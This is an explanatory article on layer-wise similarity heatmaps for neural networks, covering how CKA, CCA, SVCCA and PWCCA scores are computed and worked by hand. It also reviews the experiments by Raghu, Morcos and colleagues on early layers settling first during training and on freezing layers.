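# Layer-wise similarity heatmaps for tracking how neural network representations change during training and differ between models

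## How a layer-wise similarity heatmap is made

A layer-wise similarity heatmap is a grid in which the colour of each cell represents a score for how similarly two neural network layers respond to the same set of inputs. The layers may come from one network at a single point in training, from one network at two points in training, or from two different networks. Researchers use these heatmaps to find out when a layer stops changing during training, and whether two models that give similar answers also have similar internal representations. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, drew early examples for small image classifiers. The usual score today is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026)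 describes CKA as a standard tool for analysing how training changes language models.

### Layers, activations and checkpoints

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, puts each sum through a simple non-linear function and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each place in the list is a neuron. During training, a program feeds examples to the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. The program also saves copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a working network that people can load later and run on new inputs.

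A layer's representation of n inputs is the matrix of its activations, with n rows and p columns, where p is the number of neurons in the layer. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, such as a photograph, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of comparison methods by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), builds on this definition.

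Two representations can't be compared by matching neurons by number, such as neuron 17 of one network with neuron 17 of the other, because the numbering is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect neurons with the same number to correspond across two training runs that start from different random weights.

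Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried to match neurons between separately trained networks. They trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using an architecture close to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, and their final accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated with it most. Some neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart, but for others the best correlation was about 0.3. One explanation they consider is that two networks represent the same things with different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth without a partner.

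According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), independent runs often learn essentially the same features in a layer and differ mainly in the order of the neurons. If order were the only difference, sorting the neurons would be enough. The unmatched neurons in the AlexNet-style networks are evidence against this, at least for those networks. Sorting also doesn't help compare layers of different widths or layers at different depths. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) argue more generally in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that two networks share no coordinate system, so a single dimension of one has no counterpart in the other.

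Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks on the same toy regression task from different random starts. When they plotted the most active neurons of each second-to-last layer as curves over the dataset, the two sets of curves looked unrelated. They then plotted suitable weighted combinations of each network's neurons, and these curves nearly coincided, up to a sign. The two layers held much the same information, distributed differently across their neurons. A useful similarity index (a formula that turns two representations into one score) therefore has to compare whole matrices rather than individual neurons.

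### From inputs to grid

The first step in making a heatmap is to choose a fixed set of evaluation inputs to use for every comparison. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, used 2,048 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* (2026), which is about networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions, used 5,000 sprays. Every layer and every checkpoint must receive the same inputs in the same order, because row 12 of one matrix must come from the same input as row 12 of the other. Any random cropping or masking must be turned off.

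The choice of inputs can affect the scores more than one might expect. Khaous and Wisniewski scored speech representations by how well they reproduced the acoustic layout of vowels. When they changed which stretches of audio counted as a vowel, the gap between trained models and plain spectral features in one of their fifteen languages shrank from −0.047 to −0.002. Their default index was a relative of CKA, but the choice of inputs matters for CKA too, since any index is computed on inputs that someone has chosen.

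The next step is to run each network and record the activations of each layer. A plain layer already gives one row per input, but the output of other layers has to be rearranged or averaged first. A convolutional layer, standard in older image networks, produces a value for every channel (one learned filter) at every position in the image. For comparisons between different layers, Raghu and colleagues describe flattening this output so that each channel at each position counts as its own neuron. For comparisons of one layer at two points in training, they describe a second option, which keeps one column per channel and treats each position as a further input. Transformers produce a separate vector for every token (a word fragment or an image patch), and researchers often average over tokens. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers*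 (2026) did this for about 1,100 video clips, which gave one row per clip. Averaging discards information about where in the clip something happened, so two maps of the same model can differ simply because one uses flattened activations and the other uses averages.

Whoever makes the heatmap also has to decide what counts as a layer. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) recorded every intermediate result in their image networks, including those not usually counted toward a network's depth, so their heatmaps have many more rows than the networks' nominal number of layers.

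The next step is to centre each column by subtracting its mean over all inputs. This removes the constant part of each neuron's activation and leaves only how the activation varies from one input to the next.

The similarity index then gives each pair of matrices a score, which goes in the corresponding cell. A model with 12 layers gives 144 cells, but only 66 need computing if the index is symmetric, since the diagonal is known in advance and the two halves mirror each other. The count grows quickly when the axes show training time. Sharon and Dar trained for 4,000 epochs and kept every epoch up to 300, every third up to 900 and every fifth after that, which still leaves about 1,100 points in time and more than 600,000 distinct pairs for each layer.

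The last step is to arrange and colour the scores. The particle-physics maps put the first layer at the bottom left and the last at the top right, and all nine panels (three models, three random seeds each) share one colour scale from 0 to 1. Some heatmaps instead put the first layer at the top left, as in an ordinary table, so the diagonal runs the other way. Others give each panel its own colour scale, in which case a map whose scores all lie between 0.9 and 1 can show as much contrast as one that covers the whole range.

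### Four kinds of map

What a cell means depends on what the axes hold, and the literature uses four arrangements.

| Map | Rows | Columns | A cell on the diagonal | Must it be symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-model | Layers of one model | The same layers | A layer with itself, always 1 | Yes |
| Checkpoint-to-final | Layers at an earlier checkpoint | Layers of the finished model | A layer with its own final state | No |
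| Epoch-by-epoch | Training times of one layer | The same training times | The layer with itself at one time, always 1 | Yes |
| Between-model | Layers of one model | Layers of another model | Two layers at the same depth, if the architectures match | No |

In a within-model map, cells farther from the diagonal compare layers farther apart in depth. The particle-physics networks show a common pattern, in which neighbouring layers are highly similar and the first and last layers are less similar to each other, but still substantially so. *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* concludes from this that the representation changes gradually with depth. Each map covers a single checkpoint, so tracking changes during training requires comparing maps from different checkpoints.

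A checkpoint-to-final map shows how representations change during training. Raghu and colleagues compared all layers at each of several points in training with all layers at the final step. Each diagonal cell measures how similar a layer already is to its own final representation, so it may not be bright. The map can be asymmetric because the cell in row 3, column 5 compares layer 3 at the checkpoint with the final layer 5, while the cell in row 5, column 3 compares layer 5 at the checkpoint with the final layer 3. As the checkpoint approaches the end of training, the map becomes the within-model map of the finished network.

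Some papers report only part of this comparison. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions, computes the CKA between each layer at a chosen anchor checkpoint and the same layer at a later one. It then averages over layers, reducing a whole diagonal to one number. This average can obscure a layer that changed completely if many others did not. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) compares a single fixed reference, layer 8 at epoch 1, with all 12 layers across 120 epochs.

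An epoch-by-epoch map follows one layer, so a network with ten layers needs ten maps. Both axes show training time, and a cell's distance from the diagonal shows how far apart its two epochs are. Sharon and Dar suggest reading the map by rows. Each row compares one epoch with the rest of training, and the bottom row compares the layer with its random starting state. They also tried a hybrid map, with one run's epochs on one axis and a separate run's epochs on the other. One run used the Adam optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the other used plain gradient descent. Because a hybrid map compares two models, the values on its diagonal need not be 1, and the halves on either side of the diagonal need not match. Sharon and Dar found it hard to draw much from these hybrids and preferred to compare the two ordinary maps by eye.

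A heatmap that compares two models can be rectangular. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compares all layers of a vision transformer with all layers of a convolutional network. Because the architectures differ, the diagonal has no special meaning, and the ridge of brightest cells shows which layer of one model best matches which layer of the other. When two models differ only in their random seed, the diagonal compares corresponding layers, and its scores serve as a baseline for judging any other difference between models.

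Whether a within-model heatmap is symmetric also depends on the index. CCA and CKA give the same score whichever representation comes first, but linear regression does not, because predicting one layer from another may be easier than the reverse. Klabunde and colleagues note that a variant of CCA with projection weights is also asymmetric. If a within-model heatmap is not symmetric about its diagonal, the cause is therefore an asymmetric index or a bug.

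### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two centred representations, X and Y, of the same inputs. It finds a weighted combination of the neurons in X and another of the neurons in Y whose correlation across the inputs, ρ₁, is as high as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair, requiring the new combinations to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and repeats this until there are p₁ pairs, where p₁ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. The mean of the p₁ correlations is the mean CCA score. It equals 1 when every combination of neurons in the narrower layer has an exact match among the combinations in the wider one. *SVCCA* is a variant that first drops the directions with the least variance.

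### Linear CKA

CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each layer's representation, then compares the two layers' sets of similarities, so it doesn't need to match neurons between them.

The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ records how similarly a layer responds to each pair of inputs, where each row of X holds the layer's activations for one input. The entry in row i, column j is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j. It is large and positive when the layer responds to the two inputs alike and negative when it responds in opposite ways. The other layer's Gram matrix is L = YYᵀ. Both matrices are n × n, where n is the number of inputs, however wide the layers are, and the entry in row i, column j refers to the same two inputs in both.

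Centring multiplies the Gram matrices K and L on both sides by H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. This subtracts the row and column means, giving K′ = HKH and L′ = HLH. Subtracting each neuron's mean from X before forming the Gram matrix gives the same result.

To compare K′ with L′, write each out as one long list of n² numbers and take the dot product of the lists:

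HSIC(K, L) = vec(K′) · vec(L′) / (n − 1)²

The name stands for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, and statisticians first used the quantity to test whether two sets of variables are independent. It is large when pairs of inputs that are alike in one layer are also alike in the other. On its own it makes a poor similarity score, because doubling all the activations in X multiplies it by four. Dividing by each layer's score with itself removes that dependence:

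CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

The factor (n − 1)² cancels, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centred Gram matrices, each flattened into a vector. CKA lies between 0 and 1 because the dot product of two Gram matrices is never negative.

The word "linear" refers to the plain dot product between inputs. Other measures of closeness can take its place, and Kornblith and colleagues tried one that emphasises small distances, with similar results in most of their experiments. The linear version has a shortcut. Write ‖M‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M. Then, for centred X and Y,

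CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The numerator now sums the squared dot products between every neuron of one layer and every neuron of the other. The result is the same, but the size of the matrices depends on the number of neurons instead of the number of inputs, so it takes less computation when there are more inputs than neurons.

A third way of writing the formula explains best how CKA differs from CCA. A centred Gram matrix splits into patterns over the inputs, its eigenvectors u₁, u₂ and so on. Each is a list of n numbers with length 1, at right angles to the others, and it gives the position of every input along one principal component, a direction in activation space. The eigenvalue λᵢ that belongs to uᵢ is proportional to the variance of the activations in that direction. If the other layer has patterns vⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, then

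CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The term (uᵢ · vⱼ)² is the overlap between two patterns, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. CKA weights each overlap by the variance each pattern explains in its layer. Setting every weight to 1 and dividing the sum by p₁ gives the mean of the squared canonical correlations, so CCA gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the dominant one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a single principal component accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer, the CKA score reflects little besides the overlap of those two components.

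### What the scores ignore

An index is invariant to a transformation if applying it to the activations leaves the score unchanged. Invariance to rotation solves the numbering problem. Rotation here means any orthogonal transformation, including reflections and reorderings of the neurons. It replaces X with XU, where UUᵀ = I. The Gram matrix becomes XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so neither it nor the distances between inputs change. CCA and CKA are both invariant to rotation and to uniform scaling, which multiplies all activations by one positive number.

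Even when the CKA between two checkpoints is 1, the layer's weights may have changed. The activations may have rotated, and the next layer's weights may have changed to match.

CCA is invariant to general invertible linear maps, but CKA is not. These maps replace X by XA for any matrix A that has an inverse, and can stretch one direction a hundredfold while squashing another. In the *SVCCA* paper, Raghu and colleagues give a good argument for this invariance. The next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, so if the activations change to XA, changing the weights to A⁻¹W gives exactly the same output. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) also favours invariance to linear maps, calling it the most natural choice from the standpoint of identifiability, the study of which internal properties of a model its behaviour determines.

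Kornblith and colleagues object on two grounds. The first is a theorem that any index with this invariance gives the same score, whatever the layer has learned, when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and its representation has full rank. This happens because some combination of that many neurons can reproduce any pattern over the inputs. The condition is common in practice. For example, the first layer in the networks of Li and colleagues has 96 channels at 55 × 55 positions, or 290,400 neurons once flattened, while the standard ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images.

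Their other objection is that stretching matters to training even if a later layer could undo it. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. Networks trained from different random starts also tend to agree in their large principal components, which largely determine which inputs lie close together. An index that discards variance gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their largest components or only in their smallest.

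Much of the disagreement is about what "the same representation" should mean. CCA is a suitable measure, given enough inputs, if two representations are the same when a later layer could extract the same information from either. If they are the same when the same inputs lie near each other in both, the measure has to take the variances into account.

### Three checkpoints by hand

A case small enough for pencil and paper shows both answers at once. Take four photographs: a dog on grass, a dog on snow, a car on grass and a car on snow. Two patterns over them are u₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which separates dogs from cars, and u₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), which separates grass from snow. Each has length 1, they are at right angles, and the entries of each add up to zero, so the data are already centred. A layer with two neurons, saved at checkpoints A, B and C, gives these activations:

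| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Dog on snow | (0.5, −1.5) | (1.5, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Car on grass | (−0.5, 1.5) | (−1.5, 1) | (−1.5, 0.5) |
| Car on snow | (−0.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, −1) | (−1.5, −0.5) |

At A the first neuron is u₁ and the second is 3u₂. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are the squares of those factors, 1 along u₁ and 9 along u₂. At B they are 9 and 4, and at C they are 9 and 1. Because all three checkpoints share the same two patterns, the overlaps in the formula are 1 for a pattern with itself and 0 otherwise, and the sums are short:

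A–B: (1·9 + 9·4) / (√82 · √97) = 45 / 89.2 = 0.50

B–C: (9·9 + 4·1) / (√97 · √82) = 85 / 89.2 = 0.95

A–C: (1·9 + 9·1) / (√82 · √82) = 18 / 82 = 0.22

The Gram matrices give the same result with more arithmetic. The first row of A's is (2.5, −2, 2, −2.5) and the first row of B's is (3.25, 1.25, −1.25, −3.25). Their dot product is 11.25. Each of the other three pairs of rows also contributes 11.25, so the total is 45.

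One layer at three times makes an epoch-by-epoch map:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| **B** | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| **C** | 0.22 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The heatmap is symmetric with 1s on the diagonal, as it must be. B and C form a bright square in one corner, while A has low similarity to both, so the layer changed a lot between A and B and only a little afterwards. If C is the finished model, a series of checkpoint-to-final maps would keep only the last column for this layer, with values of 0.22, 0.95 and 1.00. Those values show the layer settling but leave out the comparison of A with B.

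On a colour scale from 0 to 1, differences between very similar representations look smaller than they do when measured as angles. A and B score 0.50, the cosine of about 60 degrees, while B and C score 0.95, the cosine of about 18 degrees. The step from B to C is therefore nearly a third as large as the step from A to B in angle, but looks only a tenth as large on the colour scale.

The same example shows why centring is necessary. If 10 is added to every activation at A and at C, as if both neurons had a constant background level, the A–C score stays at 0.22 with centring but rises to 0.995 without it, because the shared constant dominates both Gram matrices.

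Mean CCA is 1 for all three pairs, so a CCA map of this layer would be one uniform bright square. Tripling the first neuron's activation and dividing the second's by three turns A into C. CCA ignores this change because it is an invertible linear map, which the next layer could cancel. The score is correct in that the sign of the first neuron separates dogs from cars at both A and C. But the photographs have different neighbours, since the dog on grass lies closest to the car on grass at A and closest to the other dog at B and C.

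## The 2017 and 2018 experiments that found early layers settling first

Researchers had seen that early layers settle first, before anyone measured this with a similarity index. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus tracked the filters of an image classifier over the course of training. At each epoch they examined, they took each filter's strongest activation across the training images and projected it back into pixels to show what the filter responded to. The pictures for the lower layers settled within a few epochs, while those for the upper layers took 40 to 50 epochs to develop. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports the same order for AlexNet.

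Looking at filters doesn't measure a whole layer, though, and one filter can look the same while the rest of the layer changes. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which gives a number for a whole layer, and published the first checkpoint-to-final maps in the same paper.

### The SVCCA score

SVCCA drops low-variance directions before running CCA because, as Raghu and colleagues found, many of them are mostly noise. It begins with a singular value decomposition of each layer's activations, which finds the principal components and ranks them by size. It keeps the top components that together explain 99% of the variance and drops the rest. CCA then runs on the remaining components, and the score is the plain average of the correlations:

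SVCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

Here m is the number of components left in whichever layer has fewer.

Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, and its representations at two checkpoints share 50 directions exactly, while the other 150 hold faint, unrelated noise. Mean CCA is then about 50/200, or 0.25. If the noise accounts for less than 1% of the variance, SVCCA drops it and gives a score near 1.

The "99% of the variance" cut-off is ambiguous. The paper's appendix applies the 99% to the sum of the singular values, but variance is proportional to their squares. An implementation that sums the singular values keeps more components than one that sums their squares, so the two can give different scores for the same pair of layers.

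Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and used SVCCA to find the directions the two had in common. They then restricted a fully connected layer of 512 neurons to the top few of these directions, without retraining. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. When they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or for their high activations, they needed far more to reach the same accuracy. Most of the layer's directions were therefore unnecessary for classifying these images, which is a good reason not to let them dominate an average.

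### Convolutional layers and the Fourier shortcut

There are two ways to turn a convolutional layer into a matrix. The first treats each position in an image as a separate input. This works only when both representations come from the same layer, because position (3, 5) then covers the same patch of the image at both checkpoints. The second, wide version has one column for each channel at each position. A checkpoint-to-final map needs the wide version because it mostly compares different layers, whose positions don't correspond.

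The wide version takes a lot of computation. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid gives 65,536 columns, and CCA requires inverting a covariance matrix with about 4.3 billion entries. Raghu and colleagues avoid this with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel's grid of values as a sum of waves of different frequencies.

The trick works because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the activations. If the evaluation inputs include every shifted copy of every image, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge, the covariance between two positions depends only on the offset between them. Taking the Fourier transform of the activations then makes different frequencies uncorrelated, so CCA only has to compare the channels within each frequency. This splits the huge covariance matrix into 1,024 blocks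 of 64 × 64, or about 4.2 million entries in total. The transform is a kind of rotation, so it doesn't change the CCA scores.

Real datasets don't contain every shifted copy of their images, but when Raghu and colleagues tested one channel of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the transform still removed nearly all the covariance between frequencies. In a later tutorial, copied on notebook.community as *CCA for Convolutional Layers*, they recommend simpler methods. One is to average each channel over all positions. Another is to interpolate the smaller of two grids to match the larger, and then count each position as an input.

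### The first checkpoint-to-final maps

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu et al., 2017) presents maps for two networks trained on CIFAR-10. One is a small convolutional network with 13 recorded layers, counting normalisation and pooling. The other is a residual network (ResNet) with three groups of ten blocks, in which skip connections add each block's input to its output. Each network has four maps, made at 0%, 35%, 75% and 100% of training, with the input at the bottom left. The cell for the input is at its maximum in every map because the images never change.

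In both networks, the layers near the input approached their final representations first and the higher layers followed. Raghu and colleagues note that the last layers don't follow this order, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that the training labels act directly on the output layer, which has only ten neurons, so it has less room to vary than the wide layers beneath it.

Other patterns in the maps come from the architecture rather than from learning. In the convolutional network, bright 2 × 2 squares appear wherever a batch normalisation layer follows another layer, because CCA ignores the shift and rescaling that batch normalisation applies to each channel. The scores fall slightly short of 1 because rescaling changes which components make up the top 99%. The ResNet maps have stripes, which Raghu describes as a checkerboard that appears towards the end of training. Skip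 connections cause the stripes because each block's output still contains its input from earlier layers.

A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which published the paper, raised two doubts that are still reasonable. First, the bottom-up order might be a by-product of convolutional networks having fewer weights in their early layers. Second, the correlations seemed to stay fairly low until the very end of training, when they jumped to 1. They must reach 1 at the end because the last map compares the finished network with itself. But if the higher layers were still far from their final representations after 75% of training, it is unclear what was changing in them so late.

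The first doubt is about cause, because researchers still disagree on why early layers settle first. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* argues that shallow layers learn faster because they reach flatter minima, where the error changes more gently around the final weights and the gradients are more stable. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several explanations and points out that some contradict each other. Early layers may stop because they have reached a good solution, or because the error signal has become too weak by the time it reaches them. A checkpoint-to-final map can't separate these cases, since a layer that has stopped learning resembles its final state whatever the reason. The map at 0% of training is a partial check, because a layer that already scores high there started close to its final state.

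In a later experiment, the layers of a vision transformer changed together, so early layers do not settle first in every network. The order in transformer language models has to be established separately.

### Freeze Training

If the lower layers finish early, they don't need further training. Raghu and colleagues tested this with Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one after another from the bottom up. In a network with ten layers, the first layer trains for 10% of the total time, the second for 20%, and so on. For the ResNet, they froze whole blocks on a similar schedule. Over ten runs, both networks generalised better on average than with ordinary training, and they needed less computation. Raghu and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping, with a different stopping point for each layer.

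Freeze Training is weaker evidence for the bottom-up claim than it looks. Layers freeze on a linear schedule fixed in advance, not when their SVCCA scores reach some level. If a lower layer freezes too soon, the layers above can adapt to it for the rest of training, so the finished network may be accurate even though the frozen layer never reached the representation it would otherwise have had. Freeze Training does establish that these networks could do without late updates to their lower layers. Google's code page for both CCA papers, *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks*, describes the supporting experiments as preliminary and leaves other architectures and learning rates as open questions.

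Results elsewhere were mixed. *FreezeOut* (Brock and Lim, 2017), which came out in the same month as the SVCCA paper, reported a similar scheme on CIFAR images. ResNets trained 20% faster with no loss of accuracy. DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, trained up to 20% faster but lost 3% in accuracy. VGG networks, which are plain stacks of layers, gained nothing. In *Egeria* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), freezing parts of a 56-layer ResNet at epoch 20 or 50 reduced accuracy by up to nearly 2%.

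Using similarity scores to decide when to freeze layers works better, as expected if the scores are meaningful. *SmartFRZ* (2024) describes an experiment that froze each layer once its CKA with a fully trained reference model stopped changing. This reduced computation for a 50-layer ResNet by 48% and maintained its accuracy. However, the method needs the trained model before training starts. *AutoFreeze* (2021) describes SVCCA as an ideal guide for freezing but an impractical one for the same reason, because the score depends on the final weights.

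In some networks, freezing a layer saves less than half the work one might hope for, even if it is frozen at the ideal time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* that a frozen layer still has to process every input, since the layers above need its output. In *Learn&Drop*'s (2026) comparison across several networks and datasets, plain freezing cut training time by only 3.5% on average.

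### Directions that keep changing after accuracy has converged

The late changes that puzzled the reviewer were concentrated in particular directions. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) looked at the individual correlations instead of their average. They compared a layer at many points in training with the same layer at the end, and sorted the correlations from highest to lowest. They tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks, which process text word by word, on two language datasets. In each case, performance reached its final level well before the end of training, but many of the correlations were still changing.

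In a follow-up experiment, Morcos and colleagues tested whether the changing directions were always the same ones. They ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through, picked out the 100 directions that correlated best and the 100 that correlated worst, and compared each set with the layer at all other times. The 100 best stayed stable through the rest of training, while the 100 worst quickly lost their correlation with the layer. The researchers chose the worst directions for their poor match at the halfway point, so only the other checkpoints provide evidence.

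Morcos and colleagues interpret the stable directions as signal, which the network learns by about the middle of training, and the unstable ones as noise. They didn't remove the unstable directions to check whether the network stayed accurate. The earlier result with 25 directions out of 512 makes the interpretation plausible, but those directions were selected by comparing two networks rather than two checkpoints.

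If some directions are noise, a plain average of all the correlations makes a layer look less settled than it is. SVCCA deals with this by deleting directions below a cut-off. Morcos and colleagues keep them all but give more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activations, a method they call projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA). Let hᵢ be the values over the inputs of the i-th combination that CCA finds in the first layer, scaled to length 1, and let zⱼ be the activations of that layer's neuron j over the same inputs. The raw weight of direction i is

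aᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · zⱼ|

Dividing each raw weight by their total gives weights αᵢ that add up to 1. The distance between the layers is

d = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ

For example, if a layer has two neurons, with z₁ = 9h₁ and z₂ = h₂, the raw weights are 9 and 1, so α₁ = 0.9 and α₂ = 0.1. If the first direction has a correlation of 0.95 with the other layer and the second has 0.10, the plain mean is 0.53, but the weighted mean is 0.87 and the distance is 0.13. PWCCA is asymmetric because all the weights come from the first of the two layers being compared.

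Morcos and colleagues tested the method on artificial pairs of representations with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 dimensions held a shared signal, and the rest held weaker, unrelated noise. As the proportion of noise grew, mean CCA increasingly underestimated the shared signal. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA stayed nearly constant.

### Comparing separately trained networks

Morcos and colleagues then used this distance to study when networks with different random starts end up with similar representations. They used an 11-layer convolutional network and averaged each channel over all positions in the image.

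In the first of these experiments, five networks learned CIFAR-10 with its true labels, and five others learned the same images with shuffled labels. All five in the second group had the same shuffled labels, so their task was identical, but they could only solve it by memorising. Both groups reached almost zero training error. In the early layers, all ten networks were about equally similar to one another. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more similar to each other than the memorising networks were, and two memorising networks differed as much as a memorising network and one trained on true labels.

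Google Research's *How Can Neural Network Similarity Help Us Understand Training and Generalization?* (2018) suggests that there are more ways to memorise a dataset than to learn something that generalises. The output-layer results are consistent with this. Networks within each group necessarily gave nearly identical outputs on the training images, but only the networks trained on true labels still agreed on test images.

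The results depended on the measure. Cosine and Euclidean distance between the raw activations showed no difference between the groups. Mean CCA and SVCCA showed the broad pattern but overestimated the distance between networks in the early layers. Even with PWCCA, the later layers of networks trained on the true labels were still far from identical, so a baseline comparison of networks that differ only in random seed can show a fairly large distance.

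The width experiment multiplied the number of channels in every layer by factors from 0.25 to 7, again with five networks per size. The distance between networks of the same size fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest to about 0.28 for the widest. Comparing more channels could explain some of this drop, so Morcos and colleagues compared random subsets of 128 channels from the final layer, the full number in the narrowest network. Most of the effect of width arises during training, since the distance fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63 in untrained networks.

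Wider networks were also more accurate. The correlation between CCA distance and test accuracy in this experiment was −0.96. Morcos and colleagues suggest that one could predict test accuracy without held-out data by training a network several times and measuring the distances on the training images. But width varied along with both quantities, and a common cause alone can produce a correlation this strong. We can't tell from this result whether, among networks of equal width, those with more similar representations are also more accurate.

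The largest comparison used 200 networks that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had trained on CIFAR-10 for *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. The networks had the same architecture but differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Morcos and colleagues computed the distance between the eighth layers of every pair and drew the results as a 200 × 200 heatmap. Five bright blocks along the diagonal showed that the networks fell into five clusters, one of them very different from the other four. The clusters matched the learning rates, although all the networks had similar training error and many of them had similar test accuracy.

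An independent measurement supports the clusters. Earlier work on the 200 networks switched off more and more channels in each network and recorded how fast accuracy dropped. When those results are plotted against the gap between training and test performance, they form almost exactly the same groups. The similarity score was therefore detecting a difference in how the networks respond to losing channels, which test accuracy alone would not have shown for many of them. In between-model maps, if the two models had different learning rates, a seed baseline from models that share one learning rate will be too strict, and the difference may have nothing to do with whatever else the researcher changed.

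### Recurrent networks

The reviewer's suspicion about early convolutional layers having few weights applies less easily to recurrent networks. Raghu and colleagues had already tested a stack of long short-term memory (LSTM) layers, trained to predict the next word, in an appendix, and its lower layers converged faster. Morcos and colleagues repeated this with PWCCA on two collections of English text, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and found the same order in both, as well as in a deeper LSTM on WikiText-2. With mean CCA instead of PWCCA, the deeper network's curves changed noticeably and the order was much harder to see. Cosine and Euclidean distance showed the order, but with more noise.

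An LSTM's hidden state, a running summary of the text so far, also changes from word to word. Morcos and colleagues compared the hidden state at each of 20 successive positions in the text with the state at the last one. Even measured with CCA, similarity was low until late in the sequence. When they fed in the same input repeatedly, the states became very similar if the repetition began near the start of the text, but much less so if it began after a long stretch of varied text. Comparing a recurrent network's representations of "the same inputs" therefore requires keeping the preceding text the same too.

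### Which directions count

Whether a layer counts as settled depends on which of its directions are averaged. The introductory tutorial to the CCA code, copied as notebook.community's *Introduction*, shows how much this matters by comparing the second hidden layers of two networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each layer has 500 neurons, and the comparison uses 10,000 test images. The same arithmetic applies to two checkpoints of one network.

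| Score | MNIST layers | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA, all 500 directions | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest correlations | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 components | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The ideal freezing rule in *AutoFreeze* treats a layer as settled once its score passes 0.9. Under this rule, this pair would pass on the score that counts only the 20 best correlations (0.96) and fail on the other three. The 0.96 is also the least trustworthy of the four scores, because it counts only the directions that happened to match best. Pure noise scored the same way gives 0.41.

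The random column also shows that, with 500 neurons on each side, CCA finds correlated combinations by chance even in 10,000 inputs. The tutorial recommends using at least five to ten times as many inputs as neurons, and a random baseline with the same dimensions as the real data. Without that baseline, two maps with different numbers of inputs, or layers of very different widths, aren't directly comparable.

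SVCCA and PWCCA both assume that low-variance directions matter less. According to notebook.community, this assumption makes them heuristics and may fail for networks whose neurons saturate, meaning that their output levels off at a maximum or minimum. SVCCA also did badly in a later test of whether it could match corresponding layers in separately trained networks.

PWCCA also misses some changes, because its weights affect the score only when the correlations differ. In the example of the dog and car photographs, every correlation is 1, so PWCCA would show the layer as settled at checkpoint A, before the photographs' neighbours changed.

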